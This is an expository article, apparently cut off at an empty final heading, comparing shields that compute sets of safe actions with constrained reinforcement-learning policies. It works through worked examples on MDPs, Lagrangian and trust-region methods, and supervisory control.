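# Learning a set of safe actions or a single safe policy: shields compared with constrained policies

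## One safe policy and a set of safe actions

A constrained policy and a shield are two ways of keeping an automated decision-maker within a safety requirement. A constrained policy is a single rule that meets the requirement and specifies what to do in every situation. A shield enforces a table that lists, for each situation, the actions after which the requirement can still be met, and it lets a learning program or a person choose among them. Both belong to safe reinforcement learning, which draws on machine learning and on formal verification, the mathematical checking of hardware and software. If the requirement tolerates no risk, there is one largest table of safe actions. If it tolerates some risk, there is generally no largest table, so somebody has to decide which safe behaviour to give up.

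### States, actions and trial and error

Both methods start from the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent, which may be a robot, a program or a person, picks an action in its current state, and the next state is random, with probabilities given by P. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the free cell ahead with probability p, and the wind pushes it into a building with probability 1 − p.

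A policy is a rule that gives one action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know P, so it looks for a good policy by trial and error, which means trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows what it has learned so far. This is unsafe without a safeguard, because the drone would learn the effect of hitting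 a building by flying into one.

Designers can subtract reward for every crash, which makes crashes rarer but does not guarantee that none will happen, even after the agent has stopped exploring. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists this approach alongside two others. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost and keeps it under a limit, while shielding blocks unsafe actions as the agent runs.

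### Three kinds of safety requirement

The word "safe" has no content until someone states a requirement, and requirements come in three main kinds.

Under a zero-risk requirement, the agent must never reach a bad state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. A controller that opens the valve at 95 litres may therefore cause an overflow before it is allowed to close the valve again. The requirement rules out every action after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a bad state, even if reaching one is unlikely.

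A risk limit is more lenient because it lets the agent reach a bad state with at most a stated probability λ above zero. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a car whose brakes fail to deploy with probability at most one in a million. Often no stricter limit can be met. For example, a drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft cannot rule out a collision, whatever it does.

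The remaining kind limits expected cost. Each action has a cost c as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a threshold ξ. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP, and the task is to maximise expected reward among the policies that respect the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it on many trips. Suppose the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours, and half of all trips use 30 while the other half need 60. The average is 45, so the policy meets the limit, but the battery runs out on half the trips. A driver would rather have the cost stay below the threshold on every trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) treats that stricter requirement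 as a separate one among the seven it compares.

A limit on risk, the probability of ever visiting a bad state, is different from a limit on expected cost, even when the cost is 1 for every step in a bad state. The risk is at most the expected number of such steps, and Wachi and colleagues point out that some methods use this inequality to limit risk by limiting expected cost. But a policy can meet a limit on risk and still exceed the same limit on expected cost. For example, a robot that strays into a forbidden zone on one run in a hundred and then stays there for 50 steps has a risk of 0.01 and an expected cost of 0.5. If both limits are 0.1, it meets the limit on risk and exceeds the limit on cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this mismatch as a reason to extend their own method, which had handled only expected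 costs, to limits on the probability of collision.

Expected cost equals the probability of reaching a bad state if a run ends at the first bad state and the agent incurs a cost of 1 there. Dräger and colleagues use this to turn risk limits into limits on expected totals. The two measures also agree at zero, because the expected number of bad steps is zero exactly when the probability of a bad step is zero.

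### The two outputs

A deterministic policy is a function π: S → A that assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over A. Constrained reinforcement learning returns a single policy, usually after many adjustments that trade reward against cost.

A set-valued policy maps each state in S to a non-empty subset of the actions in A. A deterministic policy is the special case in which every subset has one member. In other papers, a set-valued policy is called a multi-strategy or a permissive scheduler. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) introduced the idea for decision support, where a person acts on the advice. For example, a doctor may want to see every treatment that does about equally well, then choose one based on the patient's record and the side effects.

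A policy is compliant with a set-valued policy if it uses only actions that the set-valued policy permits. A set-valued policy is sound for a requirement if every compliant policy meets that requirement. Dräger and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves between four locations while a second robot sometimes blocks its way. The robot must reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east first and then south takes 5. A set-valued policy that permits only these two routes is sound, because every compliant policy takes at most 5 moves on average.

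Soundness is easy to achieve if usefulness does not matter, because a table with one safe action per state is sound. So a second measure, permissiveness, is needed for the amount of choice that remains. In the robot example, the table blocks only one action, a move north. If the limit rises from 5 moves to 16, the table can allow that action too and block nothing.

Authors measure permissiveness in different ways. Milani Fard and Pineau add up the sizes of the action sets. Dräger and colleagues attach a penalty to each blocked action, so that a designer can mark some actions as more valuable than others. They then either sum the penalties over all states or weight them by how often the agent would face the blocked choice. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, compare shields without scores, by which policies each shield leaves unchanged.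 One shield is at least as permissive as another if it leaves unchanged every policy that the other does. This requires no judgement about the value of an action, but it leaves many pairs of shields unranked, because each may leave unchanged a policy that the other alters.

A set of permitted actions doesn't specify the probability of each action, as a randomising policy does, so whoever chooses from the set may take the same action every time. The two are easy to confuse, especially because several papers call set-valued policies "non-deterministic".

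Suppose a single decision has a risk limit of 0.1, and action a leads to a bad state with probability 0.2 while action b never does. A policy that chooses a or b with equal probability has a risk of exactly 0.1, so it meets the limit. The set {a, b} is not sound, because every policy that chooses from a sound set must meet the limit, and always taking a has a risk of 0.2.

A hybrid rule draws the set of permitted actions at random. In one example from Dräger and colleagues, the rule permits both south and east with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3, and only east with probability 0.2. A compliant policy may then go south with any probability from 0.3 to 0.8.

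### Thirty entries and 59,049 policies

In an MDP with ten states, a table that permits three actions in each state has 30 entries, while a single deterministic policy has ten. A deterministic policy that complies with the table chooses one of the three permitted actions in each state, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such policies. With twenty states, the table grows to 60 entries and the number of policies to about 3.5 billion. The set is appealing because a small table permits many policies, which a learner can search for high reward or a user can choose from by preference.

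The table is sound only if all 59,049 policies it permits meet the requirement. Pooling the actions of policies that are each known to be safe does not guarantee this. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example MDP in which the agent chooses a or b, then c or d, and the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is 0.3. Three of the four combinations are safe, but a followed by c reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. A table built from the three safe policies permits all four actions, so it also permits a followed by c.

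Deleting the blocked actions from the MDP and finding the most harmful policy in what remains makes it possible to check all the permitted policies without examining each one. Milani Fard and Pineau do this for reward by keeping only the permitted actions, flipping the sign of every reward and solving the result as an ordinary MDP, which yields the worst return that any user could bring about. The same method works for risk. If the worst compliant policy meets the requirement, all of them do, including those that randomise, because no mixture is more harmful than the worst deterministic policy. This calculation checks a given table of permitted actions but does not find a good one.

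### Before the learner or after it

A shield enforces a table of permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for a shield in the loop between a learner and its environment. It can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of permitted actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces only the choices that are not permitted. More recent papers call these arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding.

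Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write a pre-shield as a function S → 2^A, which maps a state to a set of actions, and a post-shield as a function S × A → A, which maps a state and a chosen action to the action the agent executes. Their software library passes the pre-shield to the learner as a mask with one yes-or-no entry for each action. The learning algorithm must support such masks. Several standard algorithms have versions that do, but a pre-shield may be hard to fit to the others.

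A post-shield requires less of the learner, which doesn't need any information about the shield. It therefore also works with a fixed, already trained policy, but the designer must specify what replaces a blocked action. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the learner rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner output a ranking of actions, so that the shield can execute the first safe one.

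Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable. Heck and colleagues turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices it leaves unchanged, and a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacements. Safety depends much more on which choices the shield allows and how it replaces the others than on whether it acts before or after the agent chooses. Brorholt and colleagues define a shield as any set-valued policy, so a shield's designer still has to prove that it is sound for a given requirement.

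A single policy and a set of safe actions can meet the same safety requirement in the same MDP, so the choice between them also depends on other factors. The first is what the recipient can do with the output, especially if the reward, the user or the available actions change later. The second is how much computation, data and prior knowledge of the environment each one requires. The third is which guarantee holds, whose choices it covers, and whether it holds from the first trial or only after training.

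## How constrained reinforcement learning finds one safe policy

A constrained MDP can have several cost limits. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) sets out the theory for a controller with several objectives, such as a network operator who wants high throughput and short delays. With costs c₁ to cₘ and limits ξ₁ to ξₘ, a policy must keep the expected discounted total of each cost cᵢ at or below ξᵢ.

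### A linear program over visits

Someone who knows the transition function P can solve a constrained MDP exactly. Total reward is not a linear function of the policy's probabilities, because a choice in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others. The standard method therefore optimises over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, instead of over the probabilities themselves.

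The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, then adding up, gives the expected total reward. The same sum with costs gives the expected total cost. Both sums are linear in x, so the task becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

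Σₐ x(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ for every cost i, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here β(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The equation is a flow constraint, which requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. This rules out tables of numbers that no policy could produce. The inequality below it is the cost constraint.

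To get the policy from the solution, divide the visits to a state with each action by the total visits to that state: π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). If the solution has 3 visits to a state with one action and 1 with the other, the policy takes the first action there with probability 3/4. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a state with no visits is unreachable, so the policy may take any action there.

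*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the linear program for an MDP with known rational parameters can be solved in polynomial time. This can still be slow, because the program has one variable for each state-action pair. A robot with six sensors of 20 levels each has 64 million states, so with five actions the program has 320 million variables. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives this poor scaling as a reason to look for other methods.

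The best constrained policy usually randomises because of the geometry of the program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the possible occupancy measures without cost limits as a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners, which can correspond to mixtures of deterministic policies.

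The amount of randomising is small, though, because a corner has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* use this fact to show that one action per state is enough when there are no cost limits. Each cost limit adds one constraint and so allows one more positive entry. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the matching result for a wider class of MDPs, including some with infinitely many states. It shows that with m limits, some optimal policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one. A robot with a thousand states and a single limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one of them.

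A limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state has no discount, because a crash counts the same whenever it happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that if the reward is discounted and the risk is not, there may be no optimal policy that depends on the current state alone. The agent may then have to take its history into account.

### Ten against four

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. A risky action gives a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.2, a safe action gives a reward of 4 and never fails, and the risk limit is 0.1. The agent acts only once, so the flow constraint is x(risky) + x(safe) = 1. The cost constraint is 0.2 x(risky) ≤ 0.1, which caps x(risky) at 0.5. The risky action has the higher reward, so the optimum is at the cap. The agent picks each action with probability 0.5, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

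Now suppose the reward for the safe action is 12. The risks are the same as before, so the old policy still meets the limit, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. The best policy is now to take the safe action every time, for a reward of 12. A user who has only the old policy cannot work this out, because its probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, don't show how risky each action is. The old policy came from maximizing one reward function subject to the risk limit, so somebody has to solve the program again for the new rewards, unless the designer trained a policy that takes the task as an extra input.

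### Putting a price on cost

A learner that does not know P cannot write down the flow constraints. Lagrangian methods, the most common alternative, replace each limit with a price. For one cost, they look for the policy π that maximises

L(π, μ) = V_r(π) − μ (V_c(π) − ξ),

where V_r and V_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and the multiplier μ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. Two updates alternate. The learner first holds μ fixed and improves the policy for the adjusted reward r − μc, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. It then holds the policy fixed, estimates its cost from trial runs, and moves the price to μ + η(V_c − ξ), or to zero if that number is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves. Overspending makes cost dearer, and underspending makes it cheaper.

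In the 10-against-4 example, the risky action is worth 10 − 0.2μ after the risk penalty, and the safe action is worth 4. The two are equal at μ = 30, which is also the expected reward gained per unit of extra risk allowed. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would let the agent take the risky action 55% of the time and increase its expected reward from 7 to 7.3, a gain of 0.3 for 0.01 more risk.

The same example shows why these methods oscillate. If the learner always finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and η is 80, the risky action is best when the multiplier is 0. Its risk exceeds the limit by 0.1, so the multiplier rises by 8. It keeps rising in steps of 8 until it reaches 32, where the safe action becomes best. The risk is now 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 24, the risky action becomes best again, and the learner alternates between the two actions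 forever. It never reaches the policy that solves the problem, which chooses each action half the time. Its policy always either fails twice as often as the limit allows or earns 4 instead of 7.

The Lagrange multiplier changes just as abruptly if the learner optimises it fully. For a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero when the cost is under the limit and the highest permitted value when it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Practical algorithms update both the policy and the multiplier in small steps, which reduces the swings but does not remove their cause. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

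For years, researchers avoided the problem by proving guarantees only about the average of the policies from training. In the example, the policies average out to half risky and half safe. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a guarantee is weak because the user would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each use, and the cost limit would hold only on average over the draws. Half of the policies in the example have a risk of 0.2. In practice, people deploy the final policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

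### Guarantees for the final policy

One remedy, the PID-Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty weight with a controller borrowed from engineering. The controller responds to how far the policy currently exceeds the safety limit, the running total of that excess and its rate of change. This damps the swings but requires tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that lowering one of the controller's settings from 1 to 0.001 in a simulated car-pushing task raised the violation rate from about 51% to nearly 100%.

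Entropy regularisation, a remedy with stronger theory behind it, adds a small bonus for randomness, so the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier μ. In the example, with a bonus of weight 1, the best probability of the risky action is 1/(1 + e^−(6 − 0.2μ)), which falls gradually as μ rises and equals one half at μ = 30. With the same step size of 80, μ now reaches 29.9 after six updates and settles at 30. However, the bonus also makes the agent take some inferior actions. If the safe action had a reward of 12, the agent would still take the risky one about 12% of the time. The bonus's weight must therefore be small for an accurate answer, but a smaller weight slows convergence.

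Lu and colleagues use this idea to prove that the final policy itself converges. Earlier theorems of this kind often covered only one constraint or assumed that a run could start in any state. Their theorem covers many constraints without that assumption. Their simplest algorithm updates the policy once for each change in the Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the constraints. The number of policy updates it needs grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. In their comparison, an earlier method with comparable assumptions has a rate of 1/ε^10, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many. When they tested a choice between two actions under a limit, much like the example above, an older primal-dual method oscillated and their algorithm converged.

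The criticism that these methods oscillate thus no longer applies to all of them, but it still applies to many common algorithms, which use neural-network policies. Lu and colleagues prove their results for finite tables of states and for policies that are log-linear in hand-chosen features, and they note that extending the results to more general policies often requires restrictive assumptions.

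### Small steps inside a trust region

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that became a standard point of comparison. Unlike methods that slowly adjust a penalty weight for each cost, CPO uses runs of the current policy at each step to estimate how a small shift in the action probabilities would change the reward and every cost. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated costs within their limits and stay close to the current policy. A policy is close if its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most δ. The policies within that distance make up the trust region.

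The estimates match the true reward and cost in both value and slope at the current policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent successor, explains. They become less reliable further away, which is why the steps have to be short. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one update the true cost is at most

ξ + √(2δ) γα / (1 − γ)²,

where α is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost under the old policy. The second term is the possible overshoot, and it can be large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 1,400α. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so the bound is informative only when α is below about 0.07.

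Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the limits, provided the first one is. When γ is close to 1, this update penalises change so heavily that learning would be very slow, so CPO takes larger steps and loses the strict guarantee. In their experiments, CPO trained neural networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues shows that theoretical safety guarantees were uncommon by 2024. It covers 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, and lists 12 of them, including CPO and the popular PPO-Lagrangian, as having no such guarantee. Five have a guarantee only after convergence, and DOPE also has a guarantee during training.

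### What a guarantee covers

Even a perfect solution of the linear program limits only the average cost over the policy's own runs. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on the expected total cost allows a low cost at one step to offset an excessive cost at another. The paper therefore limits the expected cost of each step separately, which is a harder requirement.

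The average also depends on where runs begin. Suppose half of all runs start in a calm area, where a policy has no risk, and half in a crowded one, where its risk is 0.2. The policy's average risk is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1. If every run later starts in the crowded area, the same policy has twice the permitted risk. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay stress that constrained MDPs lack such a policy in general, so a new start distribution calls for a new solution. They derive bounds on how much reward a user loses by keeping the old policy, which help the user decide whether to solve again.

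The guarantee also applies only when the policy chooses the actions, so it no longer holds if an operator always picks the risky one. Anyone who wants to depart from a constrained policy, even once, has to calculate the effect on cost from scratch.

### Violations during training

A learner has to run unfinished policies to improve them, and some of these may break the limit. Theorists measure these violations in two ways. The weaker measure adds up the excess over the limit across all training episodes, so episodes below the limit cancel those above it. The oscillating learner in the example looks almost harmless by this measure, because each excess of 0.1 is followed by an episode 0.1 below the limit. The stronger measure counts only the excesses, which total 500 × 0.1 = 50 over 1,000 alternating episodes.

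*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, the first primal-dual algorithm that keeps the stronger measure of violation almost constant, however long training lasts, and whose final policy also converges. FlexDOME sets its limit below the true one by a safety margin, which is wide early on, when data is scarce, and narrows as data accumulates. A bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large constraint weights (Lagrange multipliers) prevent oscillations in the updates that would otherwise exceed the margin.

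FlexDOME gives up reward by being cautious. Over T episodes, its total shortfall from the best safe policy grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for the best methods that guarantee only an averaged policy. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls after a million episodes are 100,000 and 1,000. Earlier algorithms whose final policy converges did worse on both reward and violations, and their total violations grew at least as fast as T^(6/7).

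Avoiding violations requires some prior knowledge or an initial period in which violations are allowed. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) achieves zero violation in every episode by falling back on a safe policy, which it needs only a logarithmic number of times. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations during an initial estimation phase and proves that, with high probability, no violations occur afterwards and the returned policy has none. "Zero violation" here means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so a policy that fails in one run in ten has zero violation if the limit on risk is 0.1.

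### How many trials it takes

The number of episodes needed for training depends on whether the finished policy may slightly exceed the safety limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) analyses both cases for episodes of H steps with S states, A actions and one safety limit. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best reward. This is the known minimum for an MDP with no constraint, so the safety limit adds essentially nothing to the number of episodes needed.

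If the policy must respect the limit exactly, the number of trials rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). The Slater constant, ζ, is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The learner has to aim below the limit to allow for its estimation errors, and a small gap leaves little room to do so. In the 10-against-4 example, H is 1 and ζ is 0.1, so respecting the limit exactly multiplies the number of trials by about 100. If the safe action failed with probability 0.05, the gap would halve and the factor would be 400. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for tasks without a fixed end.

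Earlier work, such as *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), often assumed a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state on request. The learner that Liu and colleagues study has to reach a state before it can try anything there, yet it needs no more trials than one with a simulator, up to logarithmic factors. But the policy it returns is a mixture of all the policies from training, which has the drawbacks that Lu and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues also measure violation during training in a way that lets good episodes offset bad ones. No single algorithm yet achieves the best known rates for keeping trials few, keeping violations few and producing a single reliable final policy.

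### The case for a single policy

Lagrangian methods and CPO need only runs in which the learner can observe reward and cost, not transition probabilities, so they suit robots and networks that nobody can model accurately. They can also handle many limits at once, since each additional cost adds one multiplier to a Lagrangian method or one inequality to CPO. The costs can be quantities such as energy use or average connection quality, for which there is no "bad state" to avoid.

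A policy that can randomise can also earn more reward. In the 10-against-4 example, the only sound table of permitted actions contains just the safe action and earns 4, while the constrained policy earns 7 within the same risk limit. After training, a drone or network controller uses the policy to compute each action directly from its current state. It doesn't need a second component to look up permitted actions, a stored model of the environment or a rule for replacing blocked actions.

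## How a shield finds every safe action when no risk is allowed

A constrained policy can be learned by trial and error alone, but a zero-risk shield has to be correct before the agent takes its first action, so its designer computes it in advance from descriptions of the safety requirement and the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues combine these descriptions into a game between the agent and its environment, then solve the game to find every action that keeps the agent safe. Their hot-water tank example is small enough to check by hand.

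### From a requirement to a game

The requirement takes the form of an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state according to what happens at each step. Some states are safe, and a run meets the requirement if the automaton never leaves them. An automaton can express rules about timing as well as bad states. The tank's three-second rule applies to both opening and closing the valve, so the automaton has to track whether the valve is open and how long ago it last moved. Six states are enough, because the valve is either open or closed and has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. If the valve moves too early, or the tank overflows or runs dry, the automaton enters an error state.

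This format covers every requirement whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps, such as "the tank never overflows". It does not cover "the valve eventually opens", because a valve that has stayed shut so far may still open later.

A second automaton, the abstraction, describes everything the environment might do. In the tank, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 while it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner is trying to reduce, because energy use doesn't affect safety.

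An abstraction can be very coarse, but it has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. In another experiment, a simulated car drives around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall.

Each state of the game pairs one state from each automaton. For the tank, a pair records the valve's situation and the water level. In each round the agent sets the valve, and the environment then changes the level in any way the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states, of which 600 are combinations of six valve situations and 100 water levels. The other two are the error state and a "paradise" state, which the game enters if the tank does something the abstraction rules out. The agent automatically wins from there, because the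 shield only has to work in environments that fit its model.

### Deleting lost states

The next step is to find the winning region W, the states from which the agent can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with every state except the error state. It then deletes each state in which every action could lead to a state outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. In symbols, W₀ is the set of all states except the error state, and

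Wₖ₊₁ = {g in Wₖ : after some action, every possible next state is in Wₖ}.

The sets can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so the process stops, leaving a set W. In each state of W, the shield permits exactly the actions after which every possible next state is also in W.

In whole litres, the tank's allowed levels are 1 to 99. When the valve has been open for two seconds, it must stay open for one more. If the level is then 98, another 2 litres may flow in and bring the tank to its limit of 100, so the first round deletes this state. The second round deletes the state in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96, because the level may reach 98 while the valve must still stay open for another second.

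Suppose the level is 94 litres and the valve has been closed for long enough to move. If the agent opens it, the level may be 96 one second later, and the algorithm has deleted that state. The algorithm keeps the state at 94 litres because the agent can leave the valve closed, but the shield blocks opening it. At 93 litres the shield permits opening, because the level can rise by at most 6 litres in three seconds, to 99. Similarly, a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may drain, so the shield lets the valve close only if the tank holds at least 4 litres.

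A rule that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

### Why the safe choices combine

The shield can permit all of these actions at once. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm would otherwise have deleted that state, and permitted actions lead only to states in W. An agent that starts in W therefore stays in W after any number of steps and never reaches the error state, which is outside W.

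This argument holds whichever permitted action the agent takes and however it chooses, so the agent stays safe even if it alternates between actions, tosses a coin or follows a badly trained neural network. Checking one step at a time therefore guarantees safety over the whole run. All the planning is done when W is computed, and a running shield only has to look up whether the next states are in W.

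The set also can't be any larger, because any table that permits a blocked action in a state of W is unsound. A blocked action may lead to a deleted state, from which the environment can force an error. The algorithm deletes a state only if, for each of the agent's actions, the environment has a reply that leads to the error state or to a state deleted in an earlier round. From a state deleted in the third round, for example, the environment can force the error within three moves.

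There is therefore one largest table, which contains every table that is sound from all the states in W. If one such table permits a and another permits b in the same state, a table that permits both is also sound. Combining failed in the example from Junges and colleagues, where a table built from three safe policies also permitted an unsafe one. When no risk is allowed, each action either keeps the agent in W or doesn't, so acceptable actions don't share a risk allowance that they could together exceed.

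The largest table needs only the current state of the game. A shield that recorded the agent's whole history would not permit anything extra. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that wherever such a largest solution exists, it directly gives both a pre-shield and a post-shield.

A calculation with probabilities gives the same table. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the average of the minimal risks of its possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. Their shield permits an action if this risk is at most a chosen threshold. Minimal risks are never negative, so their average is zero only if all of them are zero. With no time limit and a threshold of zero, the shield therefore permits an action exactly when every possible next state has a minimal risk of zero. In a finite MDP, the states with a minimal risk of zero are those in the winning region.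 A designer who knows which transitions are possible can therefore build the same shield without knowing their probabilities.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge with the shield in place. Correctness means that every sequence of states and actions that the environment, shield and learner can produce together meets the requirement, and that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action. Unlike most guarantees for constrained policies, correctness holds from the first trial and for any learner.

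Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if there is an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking that action creates some probability of a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. The proof uses an MDP in which all the next steps that the abstraction allows are equally likely. If the environment can force an error in the game, it can do so in finitely many moves, and those moves have a probability above zero in this MDP.

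Both theorems are relative to the abstraction, and the effect of a mistake in it depends on the mistake's direction. Suppose the abstraction allows for an inflow of 2 litres per second, but the pipe can never deliver more than 1. Opening the valve would then be safe at up to 96 litres, but the shield still blocks it at 94, 95 and 96. The shield interferes as little as it can while keeping every tank that fits the model safe, but this particular tank needs less interference.

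Suppose instead that a pressure surge can push in 3 litres per second, but the model omits this. The shield permits opening at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have overflowed. The correctness theorem no longer applies, because the environment has done something the abstraction doesn't allow. The shield also gives no protection from then on, because the game is in its paradise state, where every action counts as winning. A designer who is unsure what the environment can do should therefore err towards including too many possible behaviours in the model.

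The main drawback that Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge is the need for a model. They argue that it is unavoidable, because an action can be safe in one state and unsafe in another, and blocking it only where it is unsafe requires knowing which states those are. The model also has to include what matters for safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

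### Supervisors for machines

Computing a largest safe set is an older idea than shielding. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) treats machines and networks as generators of events, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". A controller, called a supervisor, can disable some of these events but can't force any. The paper reduces the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set is controllable if the events that the supervisor can't disable never take the machine out of it.

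In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge computed this largest set by starting with all the legal sequences and repeating one operation until nothing changed. Deleting lost game states works the same way, with the environment's moves in place of the uncontrollable events.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains the theory with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour. The supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button, but it must ensure that grinding comes before brewing and that every cup follows one of two recipes, either one round of grinding and two of brewing or two of grinding and three of brewing. After one round of grinding, the supervisor permits both grinding and brewing, because either can lead to a proper cup. After two rounds it disables grinding, since neither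 recipe calls for a third. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can take options away but can't make things happen, and a pre-shield has the same role with a learner.

Supervisors usually must also ensure that the machine can still finish its task, here pouring a cup of coffee, from every state it can reach. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any supervisor meets both this requirement and the safety requirement, there is a unique most permissive one. It remains unique because finishing only has to remain possible, and permitting more events can't remove an existing way to finish.

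### When the agent must also achieve something

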